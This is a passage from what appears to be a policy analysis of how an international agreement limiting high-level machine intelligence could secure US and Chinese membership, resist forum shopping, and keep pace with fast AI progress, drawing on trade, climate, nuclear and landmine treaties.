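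The record of existing treaties looks more encouraging than these models. States mostly keep their agreements, and violators face little punishment. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that most failures come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff, and that help and openness work better than threats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered that states comply so well because they choose treaties that ask little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals and may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it now plays easier pieces.

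Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If each promises a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't prevent cheating on cuts of more than about 37%.

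Retaliation works only if there is a next round, which is a problem for HLMI. A country that cheats on tariffs will still need to trade next year, but one that cheats on an HLMI limit and wins the race might no longer fear its rivals. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) proves a more hopeful result, that a climate treaty can include every state and still be as ambitious as it should be, provided that governments care enough about the future. The same problem arises if this result is applied to HLMI, because a punishment will not deter even a patient government that expects to be able to ignore it.

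### When more members need not mean weaker rules

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that wide membership conflicts with strict rules only if all members must adopt the same policy. He gives the example of eleven states ranked by how much pollution they want to allow, from least to most. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the result is the limit that the middle state, number six, prefers. If only the five strictest take part, the result is the limit that number three prefers, so excluding reluctant states makes the treaty stricter.

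The result changes if members can have different obligations. A reluctant state can then promise a small cut while the others keep their large ones, and excluding it would only lose that cut. Gilligan points out that many treaties work this way. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries individual limits on greenhouse gases, and the founders of the world trade system in 1947 admitted protectionist countries without loosening anyone else's commitments. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also call the supposed dilemma too simple, because depth has several dimensions. A treaty on HLMI could, for example, be strict about training and lenient about paperwork.

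Gilligan's solution suits most of states' obligations under an HLMI agreement. Chip-making countries could track exports, rich countries could pay for inspectors, and poor countries could promise only not to host forbidden projects. But it does not suit the limit on development itself, because developers could move to the country with the loosest limit.

A single limit would nevertheless deter few states. Most have no company that could come near it, so a strict limit would barely affect them at first, though some would want access to advanced AI in return. The pressure to loosen the rules would come almost entirely from the United States and China, but a strict treaty without them would not cover the dangerous work. The trade-off for HLMI is therefore between strict rules and having those two countries as members, and a hundred other states could join without making it much worse.

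Differing obligations can also keep a leading power out of an agreement. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, including China. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. An HLMI agreement could require much less of Kenya than of the United States, but the United States and China would both have to see their obligations as equal.

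### Membership lessons from Paris and Montreal

After the experience of Kyoto, the negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, to reject binding limits on emissions. According to Cihon and colleagues, the negotiators instead chose a "pledge and review" system, in which each state sets its own target and reports on its progress. Because this created few legal obligations, the president could join without the Senate's approval.

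A US president could leave the Paris Agreement as easily as join it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the other members still have the weaker agreement that negotiators wrote to accommodate it. A weak text may therefore fail to keep a leading power in, and losing one would matter more for HLMI than for climate. A state that leaves a climate agreement for four years emits more than it should have, but a state that leaves an HLMI agreement might finish developing HLMI in that time.

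An American president who wanted a lasting commitment could seek ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved American membership of the World Trade Organization this way in 1994. A later president can't easily undo domestic laws passed this way, so the rules for developers would probably be more likely to survive a change of government than if they rested only on a president's signature.

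The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can be strict and still grow. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. Gilligan notes that these few founding members accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Poorer countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, an example of the differing obligations he describes.

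The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join by restricting trade with outsiders and creating a fund for poorer members. A healthier ozone layer isn't a reason by itself, because countries benefit from it whether or not they join. The trade restrictions penalized only outsiders, and the pressure on them grew with each new member because they had fewer countries with which to trade ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

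Much of this could work for HLMI. A state that stays out would still benefit from the safety that other states' restraint creates, but members could deny it chips, AI services and access to their markets. The comparison is weaker for a reluctant leading power, because the United States wanted the Montreal Protocol and pressed others to join. No treaty has yet used trade restrictions to bring in a leading power that opposed its purpose.

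*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that, in theory, an agreement can start with few members and gain more over time. It also finds that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. But HLMI may be only a few years away, so the founding members would have to include the states that matter most.

### Which states must join

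A treaty would need both the United States and China. American companies lead the field, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a one-year lead would be short compared with the decades that a treaty has to hold.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread some of the capability to countries with no leading developer. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models or alter them, including by removing their safeguards. But training a much stronger successor still takes a large cluster of advanced chips, so which states an agreement needs depends on who has the chips as well as who has the best researchers.

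| What a state has | Examples | What an agreement would ask of it | If it stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | United States, China | Obey the limit on development and admit inspectors | The race would continue |
| A vital part of the chip supply | Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Report sales and refuse them to violators | Violators could buy the hardware they need |
| Large data centres but no leading developer | United Arab Emirates | Check what customers train | Developers could move their work there |
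| None of these | Most states | Refuse to host forbidden projects | Little would change at first |

Britain does not fit neatly into any row, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Taiwan is even harder to place, because it isn't a member of the United Nations. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. But Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an agreement on HLMI could admit chip-making territories on similar terms.

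The two states that any agreement needs are also the least used to intrusive rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. That is broadly right, though the United States and the Soviet Union did let each other's inspectors into missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues also conclude that only one kind of multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology has a strong historical precedent. It combines non-proliferation with norms of use, so the states that already have the technology keep it, limit how they use it and stop others from getting it.

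Washington and Beijing could accept an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more easily than any other, because it would protect their lead. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. An equivalent for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would put the stricter obligations on the wrong countries, restraining those furthest from building HLMI while leaving the leaders free to race each other.

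### What governments have signed so far

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* reported. The declaration recognised the risks of the most advanced AI and promised cooperation, but it required almost nothing, which makes it extremely shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure.

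On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published a more demanding text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it want companies to submit their models to compulsory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels.

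News reports disagree on how many countries signed. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Aguirre's count of 22 is the number of signatures, which includes two from Finland, by its president and prime minister, and one from the president of the European Commission. The text stayed open, and the number of countries rose to 21 the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and to 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

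Neither the United States nor China, the two governments whose support an agreement on HLMI most needs, was among the call's 26 original signatories. The signatories did include some useful partners. The Netherlands controls a vital part of the chip supply, the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres, and Germany, Canada, Singapore and Australia are sizeable markets for AI companies. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France were not on the original list.

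The call goes further than Bletchley did, but it binds nobody, and a government can spend years exploring an institution without creating one. The third request matters most for HLMI, because a meeting triggered automatically by capability thresholds would not have to wait for a disaster. However, the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be or what states would do at the meeting.

A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The American government did not sign, but nine companies did, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and purely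 internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

The companies' signatures cover some of the most dangerous work in the world, which the nine governments' signatures could not cover, even together. But companies can't bind their government, and they promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, those authorities are mainly American. Google and the Chinese companies did not sign, so the signatories still have rivals that have not made this promise.

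The three texts are weak evidence that asking for more means losing the leading powers, because the American government changed in between. The second Trump administration also declined to sign the undemanding declaration of the Paris summit in early 2025, so strict demands alone do not explain its absence. China's refusal to sign the September call is stronger evidence, since its government says it favours international oversight. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact will be a fairer test, because the United States and China both belong to the G20.

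### Terms that might bring them in

States that fear moving first can sign more safely if the agreement binds nobody until their rivals have joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. An agreement on HLMI could use a similar threshold, based on computing power rather than the number of states. For example, it could take effect only once its members had 90% of the world's advanced AI chips and included every country with a developer less than a year behind the leaders.

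Thresholds also give power to each state needed to reach them. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several never have. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect because, once the United States had refused to ratify it, it depended on Russia. The United States and China can block an agreement on HLMI whatever it says, so requiring both to ratify it would give them little extra power. Naming dozens of other countries would give each of them a veto for no good reason.

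All members would then face the same limit on development, but their other obligations could differ. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have obligations on chip sales that would not apply to a country without a chip industry, and poorer members could pay less and get help meeting their obligations. The United States and China would accept the same limit, reporting rules and access for inspectors. If either had special exemptions, legislators in the other would have an easy reason to vote no.

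Sharing the benefits would reduce the temptation to race. In the race model, a team whose rival succeeds receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If the agreement guaranteed the losing side access to HLMI worth half as much as winning, enmity would fall to 0.5. Two teams that did not know their own capabilities would then choose total safety without any rule. If the teams knew their capabilities, the risk would still be around one-half, so sharing could support a limit but not replace it. A promise of future access is easy to break. Members would have more reason to believe it if the benefits began early, with chips and existing AI services, and grew with each year of compliance.

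Trade restrictions on non-members would work best against countries that have few alternatives. A state hoping to host unlicensed developers would reconsider if it lost access to advanced chips and its companies could no longer sell AI services to members. China is less vulnerable because American export controls already limit what it can buy, so an offer to relax those controls might achieve more than a threat to tighten them. The United States designs most advanced chips and protects several of the countries that make them, so those countries are unlikely to stop supplying it. Losing European and Asian customers would hurt American companies, but their government might still prefer racing to accepting the rules.

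Each leading power would want an agreement mainly for the other's restraint, which no third country can supply. Neither would want to give up its freedom to race before the other did, so the limit could take effect for both on the same day. It could also be suspended automatically for either power if inspectors confirmed that the other had broken it.

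## Could states and companies move to a weaker forum?

A state that finds an HLMI agreement too strict can take the subject to an institution with weaker rules, or found one, without breaking the agreement. It can then still describe itself as cooperating. A developer can train its models in a country that never signed. Even if a central body can stop governments from moving negotiations elsewhere, it may be unable to stop companies from relocating their training.

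### How forum shopping works

Cihon and colleagues list four forms of forum shopping, drawn from research on how states have regulated global business.

| What a state does | Past example | How it might look with HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves an issue to another body | Rich states took patent rules from a UN agency to trade talks | A leading power insists that limits on training belong in a technical standards committee |
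| Leaves a body | The United States left UNESCO in 1984, partly over plans for the world's news media | A state withdraws when inspectors ask to see a new data centre |
| Creates a new body | Canada and its partners negotiated a landmine ban outside the existing weapons convention | States that reject the limit found an organisation without one |
| Plays bodies off against each other | Developing countries pressed for cheaper medicines at the World Health Organization while arguing over patents at the WTO | A state offers to join whichever of two bodies asks for fewer inspections |

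Governments move to weaker forums to gain influence or to satisfy people at home. Some choose a forum that can't bind them because it lets them show voters they are acting without having to change anything. Voluntary declarations on AI give them an easy way to do this.

The states that succeed in moving to another forum are usually powerful. An agreement on HLMI would cover almost as much dangerous work if Kenya left, but it would lose most of its value if the United States did, so the other members would offer concessions to keep the United States in. Cihon and colleagues compare a great power's position to that of a dominant buyer whom sellers compete to please. They note that the United States led most of the successful moves, although weaker states and campaigners have sometimes succeeded too.

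Companies can't sign treaties, but they can choose which meetings to attend. Leading AI firms sat on the expert group that advised the OECD on AI, but seemed to give less priority to UN forums such as the Internet Governance Forum. A body has less technical knowledge to draw on when it writes rules if the companies' engineers don't take part.

### Moving the work instead of the talks

A company can relocate its computing without any diplomacy by renting chips in another country and running them remotely while its staff stay at home. Relocation can happen even under a strong central body, as it does in shipping. The International Maritime Organization sets global safety rules, but the country where an owner registers a ship is mainly responsible for supervising it, and many owners choose a country for its low costs and light supervision.

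How easily a developer can move depends on the size of the training run. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, would take 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling for training in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Many countries could host a run of that size. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 such chips for almost four months, and few countries have that many to spare. Building new data centres takes years, so a developer that wants to move quickly can go only to countries that already have enough chips.

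A finished model is much easier to move. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they would fit on a large hard drive, and a fast connection could send them abroad in under an hour. Controls on relocation therefore have to take effect before or during training.

Some of the hardware is already spreading. The United States has relaxed its restrictions on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Emirates signed the September call for control of frontier models, so they may be a careful host, but the call would not oblige them to refuse a customer.

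### Patents, from the United Nations to the WTO

In the 1970s developing countries sought cheaper access to foreign technology through the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority. Rich countries resisted and tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which had more patent specialists and closer ties to patent owners. But developing countries had a majority there too. Talks on revising the main patent treaty began at WIPO in 1980 and broke down.

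The United States, Europe and Japan then took patent protection to the round of trade talks that began in 1986. There they could offer poorer countries more access to their food and textile markets in return. The United States also threatened tariffs against countries with weak patent protection. The resulting agreement took effect with the WTO in 1995, and countries had to accept it to join the WTO. It requires patents to last at least 20 years, and a state that wins a dispute under it can retaliate against the loser's exports.

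Patent and copyright owners, most of them in rich countries, gained the most. The powerful states all joined, unsurprisingly, since several of them had written the rules. This case also shows that forum shopping can lead to stricter rules. Rich states moved to a stricter forum because they wanted to bind others. With HLMI, the leading powers would be the main targets of the rules, so they have more reason to move to a weaker forum.

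Forum shopping continued after the agreement. Developing countries and health campaigners won a declaration in 2001 that the patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Meanwhile, rich countries wrote stricter patent rules into trade deals with individual partners.

### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners against landmines changed forums to escape a veto. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons that cause needless or indiscriminate harm, works by consensus. In May 1996 its members agreed on restrictions that still allowed many kinds of anti-personnel mine. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States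 requested. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty helped people in mined countries most. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and members have destroyed more than 50 million from their stockpiles. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. For years their absence seemed tolerable, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its people whatever Russia does. After Russia invaded Ukraine, though, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they needed mines again and left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. A powerful state outside a treaty can eventually lead members to leave, and with HLMI this could happen much sooner, because each member would see an outsider's lead growing.

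Campaigners have threatened to do the same for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. States have discussed these weapons under the same convention since 2014. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

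The UN conference on autonomous weapons worked by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a decision. On 21 November it agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both American and Russian opposition. States can now start drafting rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who said military powers had imposed many obstacles.

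The majority could leave and write a stricter treaty elsewhere, probably without the United States and Russia, or stay until 2028 and risk a text with no force. Leaving would be more useful for autonomous weapons than for HLMI. If a hundred states banned autonomous weapons, they could still stigmatise them and reduce the number of suppliers, but a ban on HLMI among a hundred states that aren't building it wouldn't affect the race to build it. The 2017 nuclear weapons ban is a closer comparison for HLMI. Its supporters negotiated it at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

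### The organisation in Shanghai

China has tried the third form in the table, founding a new body. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation because governance was "still fragmented", according to an AFP report carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten of the founders were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and others signed two weeks later. In November China became the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*).

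Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the charter article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match suppliers of AI with members that need it, help members build skills, encourage open-source work, and align members' rules and technical standards. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. With 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 of them could carry a decision, slightly under half the membership. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

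None of these functions involves inspecting data centres or limiting what anyone trains. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles that the UN would find hard to ignore. Even then, the civilian restriction would exclude a military HLMI project, and the states most likely to object to Chinese leadership are absent. The United States did not sign, and India's World reports that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has joined or is likely to. India has also stayed out, and The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) says this could isolate it.

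Much of WAICO's appeal comes from Chinese technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference in Shanghai, and argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without such models. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Small states have good reasons to accept, partly because Western governments have offered many of them little more than invitations to conferences. Guterres, who attended the signing, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

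WAICO could become a way to escape strict rules on HLMI, although no such rules exist now. If an agreement on HLMI denied advanced AI to states that hosted forbidden projects, a separate organisation for matching suppliers with customers could help those states get round the penalty. Much would depend on China, which could use WAICO to get dozens of countries to comply if it joined the agreement, or to offer them an alternative if it did not.

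### The vote at the United Nations

Weaker states tend to prefer the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote. In 2024 African states used that advantage on taxation, which rich countries had long handled through the OECD. A committee of the Assembly approved their text on tax cooperation with 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The United States walked out of the resulting treaty negotiations a few months later.

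In late November 2026 the same committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Russia's deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations.

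EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports the objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI.

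The European complaint is about forum shopping within a single organisation. Even if states made the UN responsible for all AI governance, they could still choose among its committees, panels and dialogues, so a central body needs clear rules about which of its parts decides what. The United States takes a more general position. On a trade resolution the same day, it said that the Assembly was the wrong place for matters that belonged in forums such as the WTO.

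The vote was not about HLMI, so it is poor evidence of what states think about it. Some opponents may just have disliked the sponsor or the procedure. But only 79 of the UN's 193 members, well short of a majority, voted for the text, even though it contained no binding obligations. Even a majority would not be enough, because Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind anyone, and the two countries that matter most for HLMI could ignore one.

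### When a change of forum helps

Moving to another forum can revive an idea that one state has blocked. The French government's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft text for the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, aimed to make the panel "a global point of reference" for research on AI. The United States vetoed the idea at the G7, but after it moved to the OECD, the United States helped found the panel's successor, the Global Partnership on AI, though that body could only study and advise.

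The threat of moving can also be useful. If one member is blocking an inspection rule, the rest can set a date after which they will adopt it among themselves. That puts pressure on the holdout only if the others can achieve something without that member. They often can on incident reports, testing standards and export controls on chips, but they can't do much about the limit on development without both the United States and China.

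Time is the other difficulty. The landmine ban was unusually fast, but it still took 29 months from Axworthy's invitation to the day it became law. The patent dispute took 15 years from the WIPO talks to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that forum shopping could delay, stall or weaken rules on HLMI, and the shortest forecasts now put HLMI less than 29 months away. A developer that wants no limit can keep training during the argument over where to hold the talks, even if it eventually loses that argument.

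States could protect themselves by temporarily limiting the largest training runs while they negotiate. Governments did something similar in trade when they began applying their 1947 tariff agreement provisionally in 1948, while they were still planning an international trade organisation to go with it. The organisation was never created, and the provisional arrangement lasted 47 years. A temporary limit on training runs would remove the advantage of stalling, though the leading powers would have to accept it before they had settled anything else.

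### Making it harder to leave

To help keep governments from moving the talks, the agreement could state that its limit on development overrides any conflicting treaty between members, as the UN Charter does for its own obligations. Members would have to bring proposals about the limit to the central body first, and could take them elsewhere only if it failed to act by a deadline. That would discourage governments from switching forums to cause delay, while still allowing a move out of a stalled forum, like the one the landmine campaigners made. The agreement should claim primacy for little more than the limit and the inspections that support it, so that other institutions can keep experimenting with the rest.

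Members also need a way to respond when one of them joins a rival body. Under the 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, if one member signs a free-trade deal with a "non-market" country, which most observers took to mean China, the other two can end the agreement with that member. An HLMI agreement could similarly withdraw benefits from a member that joined a body permitting training above the limit. Joining WAICO as it now stands would not trigger that withdrawal.

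Exit clauses should reflect how fast a state could do harm after leaving. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An HLMI agreement would need a notice period longer than the time it takes to train a dangerous model, with inspectors in place until the last day. The draft treaty would also require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. This requirement is stricter and more useful, since a government that has decided to race may not respect a notice period, but Washington and Beijing would find it the hardest clause to accept.

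Shipping offers a partial remedy for companies moving their work abroad. Ports inspect foreign ships wherever they are registered, and can detain unsafe ones. Members could likewise ban the sale of any AI service unless its developer proved where and how it had trained the model. A company that moved to avoid the rules would lose its customers in every member state. Excluded countries might challenge this at the WTO, so members should ask for a waiver in advance, as governments did in 2003 for their ban on trading rough diamonds with countries outside a scheme against conflict diamonds.

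Denying market access would do less to restrain the most dangerous projects. A government laboratory doesn't need customers, and a company close to HLMI might earn more by using its system privately than by selling access to it. Members would have to rely on controlling compute to restrain these projects. They could sell advanced chips only to countries that enforce the limit, and require data centres to identify the customers behind large training runs, including those who connect from abroad. Export rules can also cover goods made abroad with a country's technology, as US rules already do for some chips made with American tools or designs. Members could also apply the limit to their own companies and citizens wherever they work, much as many countries prosecute their nationals for bribing foreign officials.

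These controls depend on the suppliers agreeing before large stocks of chips build up outside the agreement. If China stayed out and learned to make enough advanced chips, it could supply developers who wanted to move, and members would have much less to withhold.

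## Could one body keep up with the technology?

An agreement could bring in the leading powers, keep them out of weaker forums and still fail because the body it created started work too late or had rules that nobody could update. These problems need separate answers, because a few governments might found a body within a year but find its charter almost impossible to amend, while a more adaptable body might take a decade to negotiate.

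### How long creation takes

Trade talks offer precedents for both quick and slow negotiation. The 1947 tariff round took 8 months, while the Uruguay Round, which involved far more countries, took 91. According to Cihon and colleagues, the first cut tariffs by 26% and the second by 38%. They also cite the Kyoto Protocol, which took about three years to negotiate. They say it took another eight years to enter into force, but it took slightly over seven.

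Security bodies are a closer comparison for HLMI. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being 44 months later, in July 1957. Its board did not adopt the first rules for an inspection system until 1961. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took much longer to set up. A working group in Geneva began on a treaty in 1980, negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the OPCW opened in 1997. The Cold War explains much of the delay before 1992, but not the four and a half years between the finished text and the opening.

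States have occasionally moved much faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 27 October a treaty was in force that required states to warn one another of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The IAEA already had the staff to organise the drafting, the treaty needed only three states to take effect, and it required little more from them than information. A duty to report AI incidents could take effect as quickly if a suitable body already existed. A limit on development would require much more of states, and Chatham House expects that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse for them than cooperation.

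Slow talks also change what the parties are negotiating about. Cihon and colleagues warn that some actors could use a delay to set up their own arrangements, which then become normal practice. If companies spent four years letting AI systems design their own successors, a treaty banning the practice would have to dismantle an established industry.

### Measuring the mismatch

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length, on mostly software tasks, now doubles about every 3.6 months. Dividing a negotiation's length in months by 3.6 gives the number of doublings that would occur during it. The last column of the table uses the longer doubling time of about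 seven months that METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025.

| Agreement or body | Period counted | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 tariff round | Talks only | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | First talks in 1986 to entry into force | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's proposal to opening | 44 | 12 | 6 |
| Uruguay Round | Talks only | 91 | 25 | 13 |
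| Kyoto Protocol | First talks in 1995 to entry into force | 118 | 33 | 17 |
| OPCW | Geneva working group to opening | 205 | 57 | 29 |

The table shows a mismatch in pace and does not forecast 25 more doublings. Two doublings multiply task length by four, and 25 multiply it by more than 33 million. The best public models can now manage tasks that take a person up to about 27 hours, so 25 more doublings would mean tasks that take some 450,000 years of full-time work. Nobody has tasks that long to test models on, and the measure would become meaningless long before then.

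Each doubling in task length is also not an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found it much easier to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling rate itself looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

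The measure works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models are around the acceptable standard at this work, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Since HLMI has to do every task, slow progress in judgement could delay it well past the date the software trend suggests.

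The pace may still be increasing, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in late November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". Even at the older, slower rate, six doublings would fit into the time it took to found the IAEA. An institution for HLMI would therefore have to open much faster than the IAEA did, or govern technology its founders had not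 seen.

### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when early choices make later reform difficult, often because those who benefit from the original rules can block changes. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization (ILO), which struggled in the 1990s to reform who takes part in its work and how it makes rules. Employers and trade unions have voted alongside governments since the ILO was founded in 1919. By the 1990s, many workers belonged to no union and campaign groups also wanted a voice, but the unions and employers had little reason to share their role.

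The ILO even had trouble getting rid of old rules. In 1997 its members agreed to let its annual conference repeal obsolete treaties. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify the change, so it took effect only in 2015. Two years later the conference repealed a 1919 treaty that barred women from night work in industry. Another amendment, from 1986, would have abolished the permanent seats that ten major industrial states hold on the governing body. It needed the consent of five of those ten, and 35 years later it was still not in force.

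The draft treaty on superintelligence could have the same problem, because its Executive Council would decide by consensus. If a third country became a leading developer, the United States and China would both have to agree to share their power with it.

Inspection rules can go out of date too. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had already declared to the IAEA. The agency's board approved a stronger model for inspections in 1997, and each state then had to accept it separately. The six-year delay was tolerable for nuclear weapons because uranium enrichment changed little in that time. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year, the amount needed would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

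A body would also need enough specialists to notice that its rules had stopped working. Chatham House points out that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) £100 million over two years, less than the largest AI laboratories spend in a week.

### How the Montreal Protocol stays current

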